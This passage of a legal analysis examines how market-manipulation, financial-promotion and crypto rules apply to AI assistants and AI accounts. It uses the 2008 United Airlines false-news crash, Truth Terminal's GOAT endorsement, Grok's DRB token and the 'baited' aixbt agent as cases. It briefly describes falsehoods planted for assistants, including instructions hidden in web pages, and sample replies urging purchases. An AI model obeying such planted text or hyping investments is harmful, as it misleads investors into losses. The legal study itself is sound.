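### The United Airlines story of 2008

False news about a company can do far more damage than a false price, because investors can't check the news just by looking at the market. In September 2008, United Airlines' parent company briefly lost about three-quarters of its stock market value after investors mistook an old newspaper article for current news.

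The Chicago Tribune had published the article in December 2002, when United actually filed for bankruptcy. It remained in the online archive of a Florida newspaper, the Sun-Sentinel. According to the Los Angeles Times' *United it fell*, the trouble began when somebody searching late at night for information about airline cancellations came across the article. It then appeared in the newspaper's list of popular business stories. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the Sun-Sentinel later admitted the page didn't show the original date.

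Google's crawler, a program that scans websites for new material, found the link at 10:36 pm Pacific time on Saturday 6 September. The crawler followed the link because it hadn't been there 19 minutes earlier, as Cohen (2008) explained on Google's behalf in *Update on United Airlines story*. Google News then listed the article.

Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstructed what happened on Monday morning, New York time:

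| Time | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Friday's close | | $12.30 |
| 10:53 am | An employee of a financial information company sends a summary of the article to Bloomberg's service | $11.85 |
| 10:57 am | The shares start to fall sharply | |
| 11:00 am | The shares reach their lowest price | $3.00 |
| 11:03 am | A headline appears on Bloomberg News terminals | |
| 11:07 am | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading | About $8 |
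| 11:16 am | Bloomberg reports United's denial | |
| 12:30 pm | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

United lost about $1.2 billion in market value at the lowest point. Shares in four other large American airlines also fell by 26% to 32% before recovering most of the loss. United's shares closed 11.2% down, even though investors knew by then that the story was false. Carvalho and colleagues estimated what the shares would have been worth without the false news and found that the price took about a week to return to that level.

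The SEC opened a preliminary inquiry, according to a Times report quoted in The Googlization of Everything's *Probe into how Google mix-up caused $1 billion run on United* (2008). The SEC doesn't appear to have brought charges, which isn't surprising under American law because the newspaper, Google, the information company and Bloomberg all passed on the story without any apparent intent to deceive.

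An EU regulator applying today's rules would have had a stronger case. The article gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at around $12. Warning signs of this kind counted against Bloomberg in the Vinci case, and the employee who summarised the article should probably have noticed this one.

An assistant with a search tool could make the same mistake by retrieving an undated page and telling users that the company had just gone bankrupt. Users would hear this in separate conversations, so the selling might be slower than in 2008. But if trading software relied on the same assistant, the price could fall just as fast.

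### The tariff headline of 2025

A false headline moved the American stock market on the morning of 7 April 2025, when share prices were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. Posts on X claimed that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had said Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. Hassett had given a noncommittal answer when a Fox News interviewer asked about a pause.

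CNBC repeated the claim, and Reuters picked it up from CNBC. The S&P 500 went from a loss of more than 4% to a gain of more than 3%, then dropped again within minutes as the White House called the report fake news. Two days later Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries, but the headline was still false when people traded on it. Legally, whether a statement is false depends on the facts at the time.

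Comparing sources wouldn't have helped an assistant much that morning, because several well-known outlets were reporting the same false claim. It would also be hard to show that a provider should have known better than CNBC and Reuters. That would be easier to show if the assistant was still repeating the claim the next day, after both had corrected it.

### When the provider knows about the error

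A provider's legal position changes once it learns of a specific error and doesn't correct it. Suppose Norvale splits each share into ten, and the assistant keeps quoting the old price, which is now ten times too high. Norvale complains, an engineer reproduces the error, and a manager decides to leave it uncorrected for three months.

The provider can no longer say that nobody knew about the error. In *Pirate Investor*, the court quoted an earlier decision that called it "classic evidence of scienter" to publish a statement despite having facts that suggest it's false. A newspaper that learns of a mistake after printing it wasn't dishonest when it went to press. But an assistant makes the statement again each time someone asks, so what the manager learned on Monday counts against the provider for every false reply from Tuesday onwards.

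Even if the provider can't easily correct one fact inside a model, it could block the reply, connect a price feed or tell users to look elsewhere, so leaving the error in place is a choice. The SEC would still have to prove a connection with trading, and the provider's lack of a financial motive would count in its favour.

The complaint has to be specific enough to act on. A message saying Norvale trades at 310p, not 420p, may be out of date by the afternoon, but a report that the assistant ignores share splits remains useful until someone fixes it. General evidence, such as the error rates Wang and colleagues measured, shows a provider only that some answers will be wrong.

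The right person also has to know that the price is wrong. Oil industry groups asked the CFTC in 2011 to confirm that it couldn't establish scienter by combining what different employees knew. The same problem could arise if a customer service worker had read Norvale's complaint but only an engineer in another team knew it was correct. In the UK, the manager's decision could support a charge under section 89 if the manager was senior enough and realised that people might trade on the price.

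Under article 12(1)(c), a provider that ignored a clear complaint would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known. Acting quickly would help. Bloomberg's prompt corrections reduced its fine by €2 million.

### When someone plants the falsehood

A false price or story may also come from someone who wants assistants to repeat it. Suppose a Norvale shareholder publishes a false report of a takeover offer at 420p a share on a fake news site. Assistants find the page and repeat the report to users, the shares rise, and the shareholder sells.

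The shareholder has committed fraud in all three jurisdictions. They wrote the false report and intended people to trade on it, and it makes no difference that many buyers heard about it from a chatbot. EU and UK law also ban attempted manipulation, so the shareholder could be liable even if no chatbot had repeated the report.

The law is slightly less clear if the shareholder hides instructions in a web page that only software will read, because under *Janus* the provider may be the maker of the assistant's reply. The SEC could instead use the parts of Rule 10b-5 that ban fraudulent schemes, which don't depend on who made a statement. Section 90 of the UK Act also suits this case well, because it covers any conduct that creates a false impression.

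The provider is a victim of the scheme, and in the United States it would probably not be liable unless it had ignored obvious signs of fraud. In the EU and the UK, it would be in much the same position as Bloomberg after the Vinci hoax. A regulator could ask whether the assistant had checked Norvale's website or the stock exchange's official announcements, where a real takeover offer would normally appear.

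The provider could fairly respond that Bloomberg sells financial news to professionals and has unusual influence over markets, so the law should expect less of a general-purpose assistant. That argument would weaken as more people used assistants to follow the markets. Regulators may also have nobody else to pursue, as in the Vinci case, where the people who sent the fake release were never found and Bloomberg paid the fine.

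## Hype and paid promotion, from influencers to AI accounts

Answers 4 and 5 both read "ZED is about to soar. Buy now", but ZED's issuer paid for answer 5. Neither answer contains a price or news that a regulator could check, so the bans on misleading statements are hard to apply. The rules on promotion depend less on whether a claim is true than on who makes it and who paid for it.

### Invitations and inducements in the UK

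The UK's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 21* (2000) restricts unapproved financial promotions, which are invitations or inducements to invest made in the course of business. An authorised firm generally needs the FCA's permission to approve other people's promotions. The section covers messages from abroad that can have an effect in the UK, so an American provider isn't exempt. Its definition of an investment can include a crypto token such as ZED.

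A breach is a criminal offence. Prosecutors don't have to show that the promotion was false, that anyone lost money or that the promoter meant to deceive. The Act provides a defence for people who took all reasonable precautions, or who reasonably believed that an authorised firm had prepared or approved the content.

The FCA considers a message an invitation or inducement if a reasonable observer would think its purpose was to persuade someone to invest. The words "Buy now" easily meet that test. The provider's best argument about answer 4 is that the observer must also consider the circumstances. Nobody at the company wanted anyone to buy ZED, and the company gains nothing if the user does. But a court could reasonably judge the reply by what the user sees on the screen, which is an instruction to buy.

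The business condition is easier to meet here than for investment advice. The FCA looks for a commercial interest, which can be indirect, and doesn't require the provider to be in the business of promoting investments. A provider that charges for its assistant has a commercial interest in its replies generally, though perhaps none in this one. Answer 4 therefore carries a real risk under section 21. The risk would grow if the provider knew that its assistant often hyped tokens and did nothing about it, because it could no longer claim to have taken reasonable precautions.

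The payment removes most of the doubt about answer 5. It gives the provider a commercial interest in that particular reply, and the issuer plainly wants the reply to sell tokens. The issuer could be liable too, because under section 21 "communicate" includes causing someone else to communicate. An exemption for mere conduits, such as internet service providers, wouldn't protect the assistant's provider, because its own model generated the reply.

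Approval would also be difficult, because an authorised firm can't sensibly approve praise that a model will word differently for each user. It can approve a fixed advertisement that appears beside a reply.

### Seven influencers and an Instagram account

The FCA's *'Finfluencers’ Charged For Promoting Unauthorised Trading Scheme* (2024) announced charges against nine people. The FCA alleged that between May 2018 and April 2021, Emmanuel Nwanze and Holly Thompson used an Instagram account, @holly_fxtrends, to give unauthorised advice on contracts for difference, in this case bets on currency prices. It also alleged that Nwanze paid seven influencers to promote the account to their combined 4.5 million Instagram followers.

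Each of the seven influencers faced one count of communicating unauthorised financial promotions, and all pleaded guilty. The FCA didn't accuse them of running the scheme or giving the trading tips. It had to show that their posts invited or induced people to invest, that they posted in the course of business, and that no authorised firm had approved the posts. Payment for a post is good evidence that it was made in the course of business.

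In February 2026 Southwark Crown Court fined five of the seven influencers between £600 and £3,750 and discharged the other two without a fine, according to the FCA's *Influencers fined for issuing unauthorised financial promotions*. The fines totalled £7,082, and the court ordered the seven to pay another £14,415 in costs.

Lauren Goodger received the largest fine, although the judge accepted that she "didn't appreciate" that she was doing anything wrong, the law firm Lewis Silkin reported. The firm found this hard to believe. In 2019 the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which enforces the UK advertising industry's code, had upheld complaints about her promotion of a weight-loss product. Ignorance of the law was no defence, and a provider would likewise gain little from claiming that it didn't know about section 21.

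The penalties are small compared with the cost of bringing such cases. Professional Adviser's *Cost of FCA action over illegal finfluencer promotions hits almost £250,000* (2026) covered the FCA's spending on two operations against "finfluencers", or financial influencers. The prosecutions have continued, and in April 2026 the FCA (2026) announced a guilty plea from Aaron Chalmers, a reality television star, as part of a week of action by 17 regulators. A court sentenced Chalmers and another influencer, Jason Agbodza, in November for promoting an unauthorised currency trading scheme, according to Investment Week's *‘Cheeky, colourful and full of mischief’* (2026). A large AI company could easily afford fines like Goodger's, but would probably worry more about a criminal conviction.

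### Undisclosed payments in the United States

American law deals less with who may promote an investment than with whether they disclose being paid. *Kim Kardashian Settles SEC Charges for Unlawfully Touting Crypto Security* (2022) quotes Section 17(b) of the Securities Act, which requires anyone who publicises a security in return for payment from an issuer, underwriter or dealer to fully disclose the payment and its amount. (An underwriter helps an issuer sell new securities, and a dealer trades securities on its own account.) The rule also covers indirect payments and promises of later payment.

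In June 2021 Kim Kardashian posted about EMAX, a crypto token, to her 225 million Instagram followers. The token's issuer, EthereumMax, had paid her $250,000. The post linked to a website with instructions for buying the token. It also carried the tag "#AD", as Popular Science's *SEC fines Kim Kardashian $1.27 million for ‘unlawfully touting’ a cryptocurrency* (2022) noted, but the SEC didn't consider that enough. Its enforcement director said promoters must disclose the nature, source and amount of what they receive.

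Kardashian settled in October 2022 without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2022). She paid a $1 million penalty and about $260,000 to cover her fee and interest, and agreed not to promote crypto securities for three years.

If the case had gone to trial, the SEC would have had to prove that the payment came from the issuer, that Kardashian hadn't properly disclosed it, and that EMAX was a security. Venable's *Keeping Up with Disclosures* (2022) explained that the SEC considered EMAX a security because buyers would expect to profit from the company's efforts. The SEC would not have had to show that Kardashian had said anything false or that her followers had lost money.

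Answer 4 can't break section 17(b), because nobody paid for it. Answer 5 breaks that section if ZED is a security and the reply doesn't disclose the payment. A "Sponsored" label would have the same weakness as "#AD", because it would leave out who paid and how much. If the issuer paid a few cents each time the reply appeared, the provider would probably have to disclose that rate.

Section 17(b) leaves a significant gap because it covers only payments from an issuer, underwriter or dealer. An investor who owned a tenth of all ZED tokens and wanted to sell them might be none of these. If that investor paid for answer 5, the SEC would have to rely on its general antifraud rules, most of which require scienter. Scienter would still be easier to prove here than in a case of honest error, because someone at the provider would have agreed to take the money and hide the payment.

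### Deceptive advertising

Consumer law also covers hidden advertising, usually whether or not the product is a security. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against practices likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove intent. The FTC has used this power against crypto companies, including the failed lender Celsius.

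Under the FTC's endorsement guides, people who recommend a product should clearly disclose any payment from its seller. In 2023 the FTC revised the guides to cover endorsers who only appear to be people, such as computer-generated influencers. A company that runs an AI account therefore can't avoid the guides on the grounds that no human holds the opinion.

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. EU law has a similar ban. It also forbids hiding paid advertisements or paid rankings in search results, which arguably include a chatbot's reply to "Which token should I buy?"

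Answer 5 would probably break all these rules, because users would think they were reading the assistant's own assessment. Answer 4 is harder to challenge. Its claim that ZED is about to soar has no basis, but the provider isn't selling ZED and has hidden no payment. A consumer regulator might find it easier to examine how the provider advertised its assistant.

UKCFA's *AI, the Regulatory Perimeter, and the Next Retail Investment Trap* argues that AI outside the regulatory perimeter can describe unregulated investments fluently and confidently, while licensed firms' AI may become cautious and full of disclaimers. Money would then move to the least regulated services. The paper also doubts that the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) could police AI assistants, which might be outside its jurisdiction.

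The argument has some merit for products that financial law doesn't cover. It is weaker for shares and many tokens, because section 21 restricts unlicensed businesses more than licensed ones. The Competition and Markets Authority can also act if the ASA can't.

### Truth Terminal and GOAT

Truth Terminal, also called Terminal of Truths, is an AI account on X that helped to make an obscene joke worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Helm reported in The Information that Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, released it in 2024. It ran on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that Ayrey had trained further on material including a paper inspired by a conversation between two copies of Anthropic's Claude. The two copies had generated a mock religion based on "goatse", a shock image from the early internet.

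In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent the account $50,000 in bitcoin, which he called an unconditional research grant. On 10 October the account posted that "Goatseus Maximus will fulfill the prophecies of the ancient memeers". A few hours later, according to the crypto news site Unchained, someone used the website Pump.fun to create a token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. The creator is anonymous. CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024) put the cost of issuing the token at under $2.

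GOAT holders kept tagging the account, and it began to promote the token. On 11 October it posted, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana" (the blockchain GOAT runs on). In another post it promised to make its followers rich.

The market value in the table is the token's price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, about one billion. The figures come from CoinDesk, Unchained and Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024).

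| Date in October 2024 | Event | Market value of GOAT |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | The account endorses GOAT | $1.8 million just beforehand |
| 12 | The account's crypto address receives 1.9 million GOAT | |
| 14 | | Over $150 million |
| 15 | Posts claiming that an AI created the token go viral | Over $225 million |
| 16 | | High of $346 million |

The price rose about 190-fold in five days, but the endorsement wasn't the only cause. DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* reported that the token doubled in value on 15 October, after another X account posted about Andreessen's money and many readers wrongly concluded that the AI had created GOAT. The token's market value passed $1 billion in mid-November, but it had lost more than 90% of that by the following spring.

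About 20,000 wallets held GOAT in mid-October, and the top 50 held 30.5% of it. Ayrey owned some, but said he deliberately kept his holding small so that greed wouldn't influence him. Andreessen said he owned none. The tokens sent to the account's address were worth about $526,000 at the time of Unchained's report, and none had been sold. Software can't own property, so the tokens presumably belonged to whoever controlled the address, and DL News reported that Ayrey appeared to have created it.

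Reports differ on how much control Ayrey had over the posts. According to CoinDesk, he said in July 2024 that he approved them before publication. DL News reported that he monitored them in case he had to stop a racist one, and that he had deleted only two. He told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, "I select branches on this", meaning he chose among the model's possible continuations. In every version, he could decide what stayed online. That would probably make him the maker of the statements under *Janus*, the Supreme Court decision that treats whoever has ultimate authority over a statement as its maker.

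Protos argued that the legal duties on promotion therefore fell on Ayrey, not a bot. That is right, but he didn't necessarily breach them. Section 17(b) would be hard to apply, partly because the SEC's staff said in February 2025 that typical memecoins (tokens based on jokes) aren't securities. The SEC would also have to show a payment from an issuer, underwriter or dealer. The 1.9 million tokens arrived after the endorsement, and DL News said they came from other investors.

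Section 21 doesn't require a payment from the issuer, and UK users could read the posts. The FCA could argue that Ayrey's GOAT holdings gave him a commercial interest in the endorsement. He could reply that Truth Terminal was an experiment that strangers had built a market around, and that he wasn't acting in the course of business.

The case against him would have been stronger if the account had started promoting tokens in return for gifts. Other groups of traders sent it hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of their own memecoins, hoping for a mention. When CoinDesk reported this on 16 October, the account had promoted only GOAT.

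### Grok and DebtReliefBot

On 7 March 2025 a user on X asked Grok what to call a new token. Grok suggested "DebtReliefBot" and the ticker DRB, which it called "short, memorable", according to the crypto news site ForkLog. The token then launched through Bankr, an automated service that creates tokens when people tag it on X.

Reports disagree about who launched the $DRB token. Peaster (2025) wrote in *The Bankr $DRB Surge* that the user did. According to CoinGlass' *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X*, Grok's own reply led Bankr to create the token. A crypto wallet tied to Grok's account first needed five million of Bankr's tokens, which someone from Bankr's community sent.

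DRB reached a market value of more than $40 million before settling at around $18 million, according to Coinlive. The wallet tied to Grok received a share of the trading fees as the token's creator, and ForkLog put the wallet's earnings at $270,000. Users then got Grok to help launch 16 more tokens, hoping to profit from Grok's name. Bankr's pseudonymous founder, Deployer, stopped the service from answering Grok in response.

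Grok's reply praised a name but didn't tell anyone to buy the token, so it is much weaker evidence of promotion than answer 4 or Truth Terminal's endorsement. A regulator might start with the user who asked for the name, especially if they bought DRB early and then encouraged others to buy it. Deployer ran Bankr, the service that created the token, so a regulator could also ask whether Bankr needed a licence.

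xAI, Grok's provider, would be the obvious target if Grok later recommended DRB to the public. The fees might then look like payment for the recommendation, but only if xAI could spend them. Strangers set up this arrangement, and a company shouldn't become a paid promoter because someone sends money to a wallet that it doesn't control. The position would change if xAI took the money and let the recommendations continue.

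### aixbt

The AI agent aixbt posts commentary about crypto markets on X. Its developers launched it in late 2024 using Virtuals Protocol, a platform for creating AI agents, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). The person who oversees it is known only as rxbt.

Market commentary isn't automatically promotion. A post saying that trading in ZED has doubled is information, while a post telling followers to buy ZED before the price rises resembles answer 4. If a token's issuer paid for a favourable post, the post would resemble answer 5. The agent also has its own token, AIXBT, so anyone who runs the account and holds AIXBT could profit from posts that draw attention to the project.

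An incident in March 2025 showed how hard it can be to tell who is responsible for such an account. Someone obtained about $100,000 worth of the cryptocurrency ether (55.5 ether) from the agent's wallet. The account posted that it had been "baited" into sending the money, and seemed to put the loss at only 30 ether, according to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*. But rxbt denied that anyone had tricked the AI and blamed unauthorised access to its control dashboard. Protos doubted whether the account was an autonomous agent.

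A regulator could treat rxbt as responsible for aixbt's posts, since rxbt's team could pause the agent's dashboard and change its security keys. The regulator would first have to learn who rxbt is, perhaps by asking X, Virtuals or a crypto exchange. The creator of GOAT would be just as hard to find. An established provider such as xAI has a known address, which makes it easier to sue even when it has done less to promote a token.

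### Advertising and referral fees in assistants

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users of its free service and its cheapest subscription, Go. The ads would appear below replies, be labeled and relate to the conversation. OpenAI said that they wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers or appear near sensitive or regulated topics, "like health, mental health or politics". Investing is regulated, but OpenAI didn't include it in its examples.

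If OpenAI keeps advertisers out of its answers, advertising can't produce answer 5 in ChatGPT. ZED's issuer could at most buy a labelled advertisement, which an authorised British firm could check and approve in advance. The advertisement might still affect how users read a neutral reply about ZED just above it.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of advertising, including sponsored links and paid product placements in its replies. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. That plan is closer to answer 5, because the payment would affect the suggestion itself. For a financial product, a label might satisfy consumer law, but section 21 would still require an authorised firm's approval.

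Google, which shows advertisements in its AI search results, requires financial advertisers in the UK to prove that the FCA has authorised them or that they are exempt. All the large social media platforms have policies that allow such advertisements only if an authorised firm has placed or approved them, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). These policies cover what advertisers submit, so they would not cover answer 4, which has no advertiser, and might not cover answer 5 if the provider called the payment a partnership.

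A referral fee is harder for users to notice than an advertisement. The company being recommended pays only if the user buys something or opens an account, often through a link that identifies who referred them. OpenAI launched a checkout service in ChatGPT in September 2025 and charged merchants a fee for each completed purchase. It said the fee didn't affect which products ChatGPT showed.

A crypto exchange or broker could offer a provider similar terms. The provider would then earn more if users who asked its assistant about ZED went on to open accounts.

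In the UK, section 21 could cover a reply such as "Open an account with this broker", because investment activity includes entering into agreements for certain investment services. In the United States, section 17(b) might not apply to the same words, because they describe a broker rather than a security. The FTC's guides would still call for the fee to be disclosed.

Regulators can't identify paid placement just by counting recommendations, because assistants favour some companies even when nobody has paid. Regulators could also check contracts, examine the instructions the provider gave the model, and compare replies from before and after the payments began. If the assistant rarely mentioned ZED in May but recommended it to thousands of people in June, after its issuer had signed a contract, regulators would have good reason to question the provider.

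## Where crypto statements fall outside the rules

An assistant that tells an American to buy shares in a bitcoin fund is giving advice about a security, but one that tells them to buy bitcoin itself is not, even though the two prices move together. The Investment Advisers Act and the touting ban in section 17(b) apply only to securities, so a provider's duties can depend on how a third party designed and sold the token its assistant discusses. European and British law classify tokens differently, so the same advice about a token could be unregulated in New York but require a licence in Paris.

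### When a token is a security in the United States

The statutory list of securities includes shares but not tokens, so the SEC usually has to show that a token's buyers entered an "investment contract", which is on the list. Under *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), an investment contract exists if people put money into a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others. In that case, a company sold plots in a Florida citrus grove and offered to manage them for the buyers.

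The SEC's *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*, dated 27 February 2025, applied this test to memecoins. Buyers of a typical memecoin don't fund a business, and nobody undertakes to build one, so the price depends on speculation and market sentiment. The staff concluded that such coins aren't securities and that federal securities law doesn't protect the people who buy or hold them. Buyers probably don't have a reasonable expectation of profit from promoters' efforts, even when those promoters hype a coin on social media and get it listed on trading platforms.

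The SEC staff statement on memecoins has no legal force, and it doesn't protect anyone who calls an ordinary security a memecoin to avoid the law. It left fraud to other federal and state agencies. Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues (2025) wrote in *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities* that who would oversee these coins was an open question.

A year later the SEC itself issued an interpretation, which the CFTC agreed to follow. The SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) sorts tokens into five categories, but says that some fit none and others fit more than one. The table applies the categories to different versions of ZED.

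| What ZED might be | Category | Is it a security? |
|---|---|---|
| A digital form of Norvale's shares | Digital security | Yes |
| The token people use to pay fees on a working blockchain | Digital commodity | No |
| A joke about a cat | Digital collectible | No |
| A conference ticket | Digital tool | No |
| A token designed to stay worth one dollar | Stablecoin | Depends on its type and issuer |

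The interpretation classes bitcoin, ether, Solana, XRP, Dogecoin and Shiba Inu as digital commodities. It classes WIF as a collectible, although WIF is a dog-themed token like Dogecoin and Shiba Inu. The difference hardly matters to a chatbot's provider, since neither category is a security.

A "no" in the table isn't final, because a token that isn't a security can still come under securities law if its issuer sells it by promising essential managerial work from which buyers would reasonably expect to profit. A plan with staff, funding and dated milestones would probably be enough, but vague promises wouldn't. According to Paul Weiss' *SEC and CFTC Release Interpretation on Application of Federal Securities Laws*, this arrangement, called an investment contract, ends when the issuer keeps its promises or when nobody can reasonably expect it to anymore.

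Advice to buy ZED could therefore be advice about a security in March but not in October, even if the token itself hasn't changed. Later trades also lose the protection of securities law if the project visibly fails, which is when people stuck with ZED have the strongest motive to hype it.

### Promises that a chatbot invents

The SEC and CFTC don't count promises by third parties unless the issuer authorised them or colluded in them. Suppose an assistant falsely tells a user that ZED's developers plan to launch a payments app in June. The user may buy ZED because of it, but the false claim doesn't bring ZED under securities law.

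In answer 5, ZED's issuer paid for the statement, so the third-party limit probably doesn't apply. But "ZED is about to soar. Buy now" doesn't promise that anyone will do any work, so it probably wouldn't create an investment contract. Section 17(b) would apply only if the issuer had made more substantial promises elsewhere. An issuer with a business plan therefore has to make sure that paid praise discloses the payment, but an issuer that offers only hype may not have to, which is strange for a rule meant to protect investors.

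Some advice about tokens still counts as advice about securities. "Sell your Norvale shares and buy ZED" counts because it includes advice to sell shares. The SEC's staff interprets advice about types of investment broadly, so it could also count advice to hold tokens instead of shares.

Courts must follow *Howey* and, since *Loper Bright*, need not defer to the SEC's interpretation. A future SEC could also change that interpretation. A private investor could still argue that a particular memecoin was a security, but the SEC is unlikely to bring that case for now.

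### The bill that stalled in the Senate

Congress passed a law on stablecoins, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. The CLARITY Act would have set rules for the wider crypto market and settled which regulator oversees which tokens. On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on advancing it, short of the 60 votes needed. All the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

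The CLARITY Act lapses if it doesn't pass by 3 January 2027. In mid-November, Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, considered passage unlikely because Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections and Republicans needed their votes to pass the bill before then. Part of the dispute was about tokens that resemble shares. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, said the bill covered anything economically or functionally equivalent to a security and accused Democrats of voting against closing a loophole they had complained about. Bulusu (2026), in *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*, reported that a study by the crypto exchange Bybit and DefiLlama Research also rated the bill's chances as poor. House Democrats are discussing a broader bill of their own.

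The SEC has moved towards lighter regulation. In August it proposed two exemptions from registration for token issuers and a safe harbour from classification as securities (Randall, 2026, *Atkins*). In November, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen urged the agency to withdraw two crypto measures that they said would weaken investor protection (Ishtiaque, 2026, *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*). A safe harbour would make it easier for an assistant's provider to know that ZED isn't a security, and fewer of the assistant's remarks about tokens would come under the Advisers Act or section 17(b).

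### What the CFTC can and can't do

A token that isn't a security may be a commodity, which would give the CFTC some authority over it. Under the March interpretation, almost any such token could meet the statutory definition of a commodity, except stablecoins issued under the GENIUS Act. But Willkie's *CFTC's Spot Trading Crypto Initiative and Request for Comment* (2025) explains that in spot markets, where people buy an asset outright, the CFTC can act only against fraud and manipulation.

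The CFTC has used that power against people who talk about tokens. In 2018 a federal court ordered Patrick McDonnell to pay more than $1.1 million in a CFTC case. He had offered crypto trading advice, taken customers' money and disappeared. In 2021 the CFTC sued John McAfee, the antivirus entrepreneur, alleging that he secretly bought tokens, recommended them on Twitter as long-term investments and sold them when the price rose. A provider that used its assistant to promote ZED in the same way would face the same kind of case.

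The CFTC can't supervise the spot market day to day. It doesn't license spot exchanges, so it can't make them watch for manipulation or keep customers' tokens separate from their own. It doesn't license people who give advice about spot tokens either. If answer 3 were advice to put £4,000 into ZED instead of Norvale, the provider wouldn't have to register with the CFTC, and probably not with the SEC either. McDonnell's advice business was illegal because he defrauded his customers. The CFTC couldn't have acted against an honest competitor for giving terrible advice.

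However, under the Commodity Exchange Act, a retail commodity trade made with leverage, margin or financing comes under the CFTC's full jurisdiction unless the customer actually receives the commodity within 28 days, according to Katten's *CFTC Launches Listed Spot Crypto Trading Initiative*. Advising on such trades can make someone a commodity trading advisor. "Use your £4,000 to buy £12,000 of ZED on margin" might therefore require a licence, even though "put £4,000 into ZED" doesn't. The exemption for untailored advice wouldn't apply, because the reply uses the customer's own figures.

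The CFTC has been trying to bring more leveraged trading onto exchanges it supervises. Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Announces Launch of First Leveraged Spot Cryptocurrency* describes the first leveraged spot crypto product, which Bitnomial listed in December 2025. Before the Senate vote, CFTC chairman Michael Selig said that if the CLARITY Act didn't advance, he would have staff move quickly on rules under the agency's existing powers. Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026) describes a plan for a new kind of exchange, a "crypto asset market", for leveraged or margined trading. The plan doesn't appear to cover someone who buys ZED with their own savings.

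### MiCA and advice about tokens

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation covers most tokens that people can transfer and store electronically on a blockchain or similar ledger, including memecoins, whether or not they resemble investment contracts. Since the end of 2024, firms have needed a licence to provide crypto services, although countries could give existing firms until July 2026 to get one.

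Advice is one of those services. MiCA defines it as a personalised recommendation to a client about a transaction in crypto-assets or about the use of a crypto service. Answer 3 meets the first part if it recommends ZED. Recommending an exchange for this user to open an account with could meet the second part, even if the reply named no token.

As with shares, a licensed adviser has to find out about the client's circumstances before recommending anything, which the assistant in answer 3 didn't do.

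A provider may have a weaker defence for statements about ZED than for those about Norvale. MiCA has no equivalent of MiFID II's exemption for advice given in the course of other work, so the provider would have to argue that crypto advice isn't its occupation or business at all. No court seems to have ruled on that argument. Like MiFID II, MiCA lets foreign firms serve customers who approach them entirely on their own initiative, but not if the firm has solicited customers in the EU.

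### MiCA's ban on manipulation

Much of Article 91, which bans market manipulation, copies the EU's rules for shares. Like those rules, it covers people who should have known that the information they spread was false, as in Bloomberg's case.

The rule also covers people who buy a token, voice an opinion about it through the media, and then profit from the effect on its price, unless they disclose their interest to the public when they voice the opinion. The opinion doesn't have to be false or insincere. Someone who buys ZED and believes it will soar can break the rule by saying so in the media without disclosing their stake, then selling after the price rises in response.

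A provider that holds no ZED can't break the rule. Answer 5 might break it, depending on how the issuer paid the provider. A cash fee would give the provider no stake in ZED's price. If the fee were a million ZED tokens, the provider would have a stake, and selling them after the assistant had praised ZED to thousands of users would look much like the conduct the rule describes. The provider could argue that private chats aren't media, but that would be harder to argue for the person behind a public AI account such as Truth Terminal.

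Several gaps remain:

- **Tokens that no platform lists.** Article 91 applies only after someone has asked a trading platform to admit the token. Once a platform has admitted it, the ban also covers trades elsewhere. A new memecoin that trades only in an automated pool is outside the ban, though personalised advice to buy it still needs a licence.
- **Unique tokens.** MiCA leaves out tokens that are truly one of a kind, such as a single digital artwork. Splitting the artwork into interchangeable parts would bring the parts back in.
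- **Services with no intermediary.** MiCA isn't meant to cover a service that runs in a fully decentralised way, so there may be no firm to license behind a pool.
- **Tokens with no identifiable issuer.** Nobody has to publish the disclosure document that MiCA normally requires for a public sale.

Tokenised shares are outside MiCA as well, but they aren't unregulated. They are financial instruments, so MiFID II and the Market Abuse Regulation apply.

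### The new UK regime

The crypto market regulations that Parliament approved in early 2026 take effect on 25 October 2027. From then on, firms will need FCA authorisation to run a trading platform, deal in tokens, arrange deals, hold tokens for customers, arrange staking (locking up tokens to help run a blockchain in return for rewards) or issue stablecoins in the UK.

Advice isn't on the new regime's list of regulated activities, and the regime doesn't extend Article 53 to ordinary tokens. That article covers advice on a token only if the token is also a conventional investment, such as a digital share. A British exchange will therefore need authorisation to sell ZED, but someone who advises a saver to put half their money into ZED won't need it for that advice.

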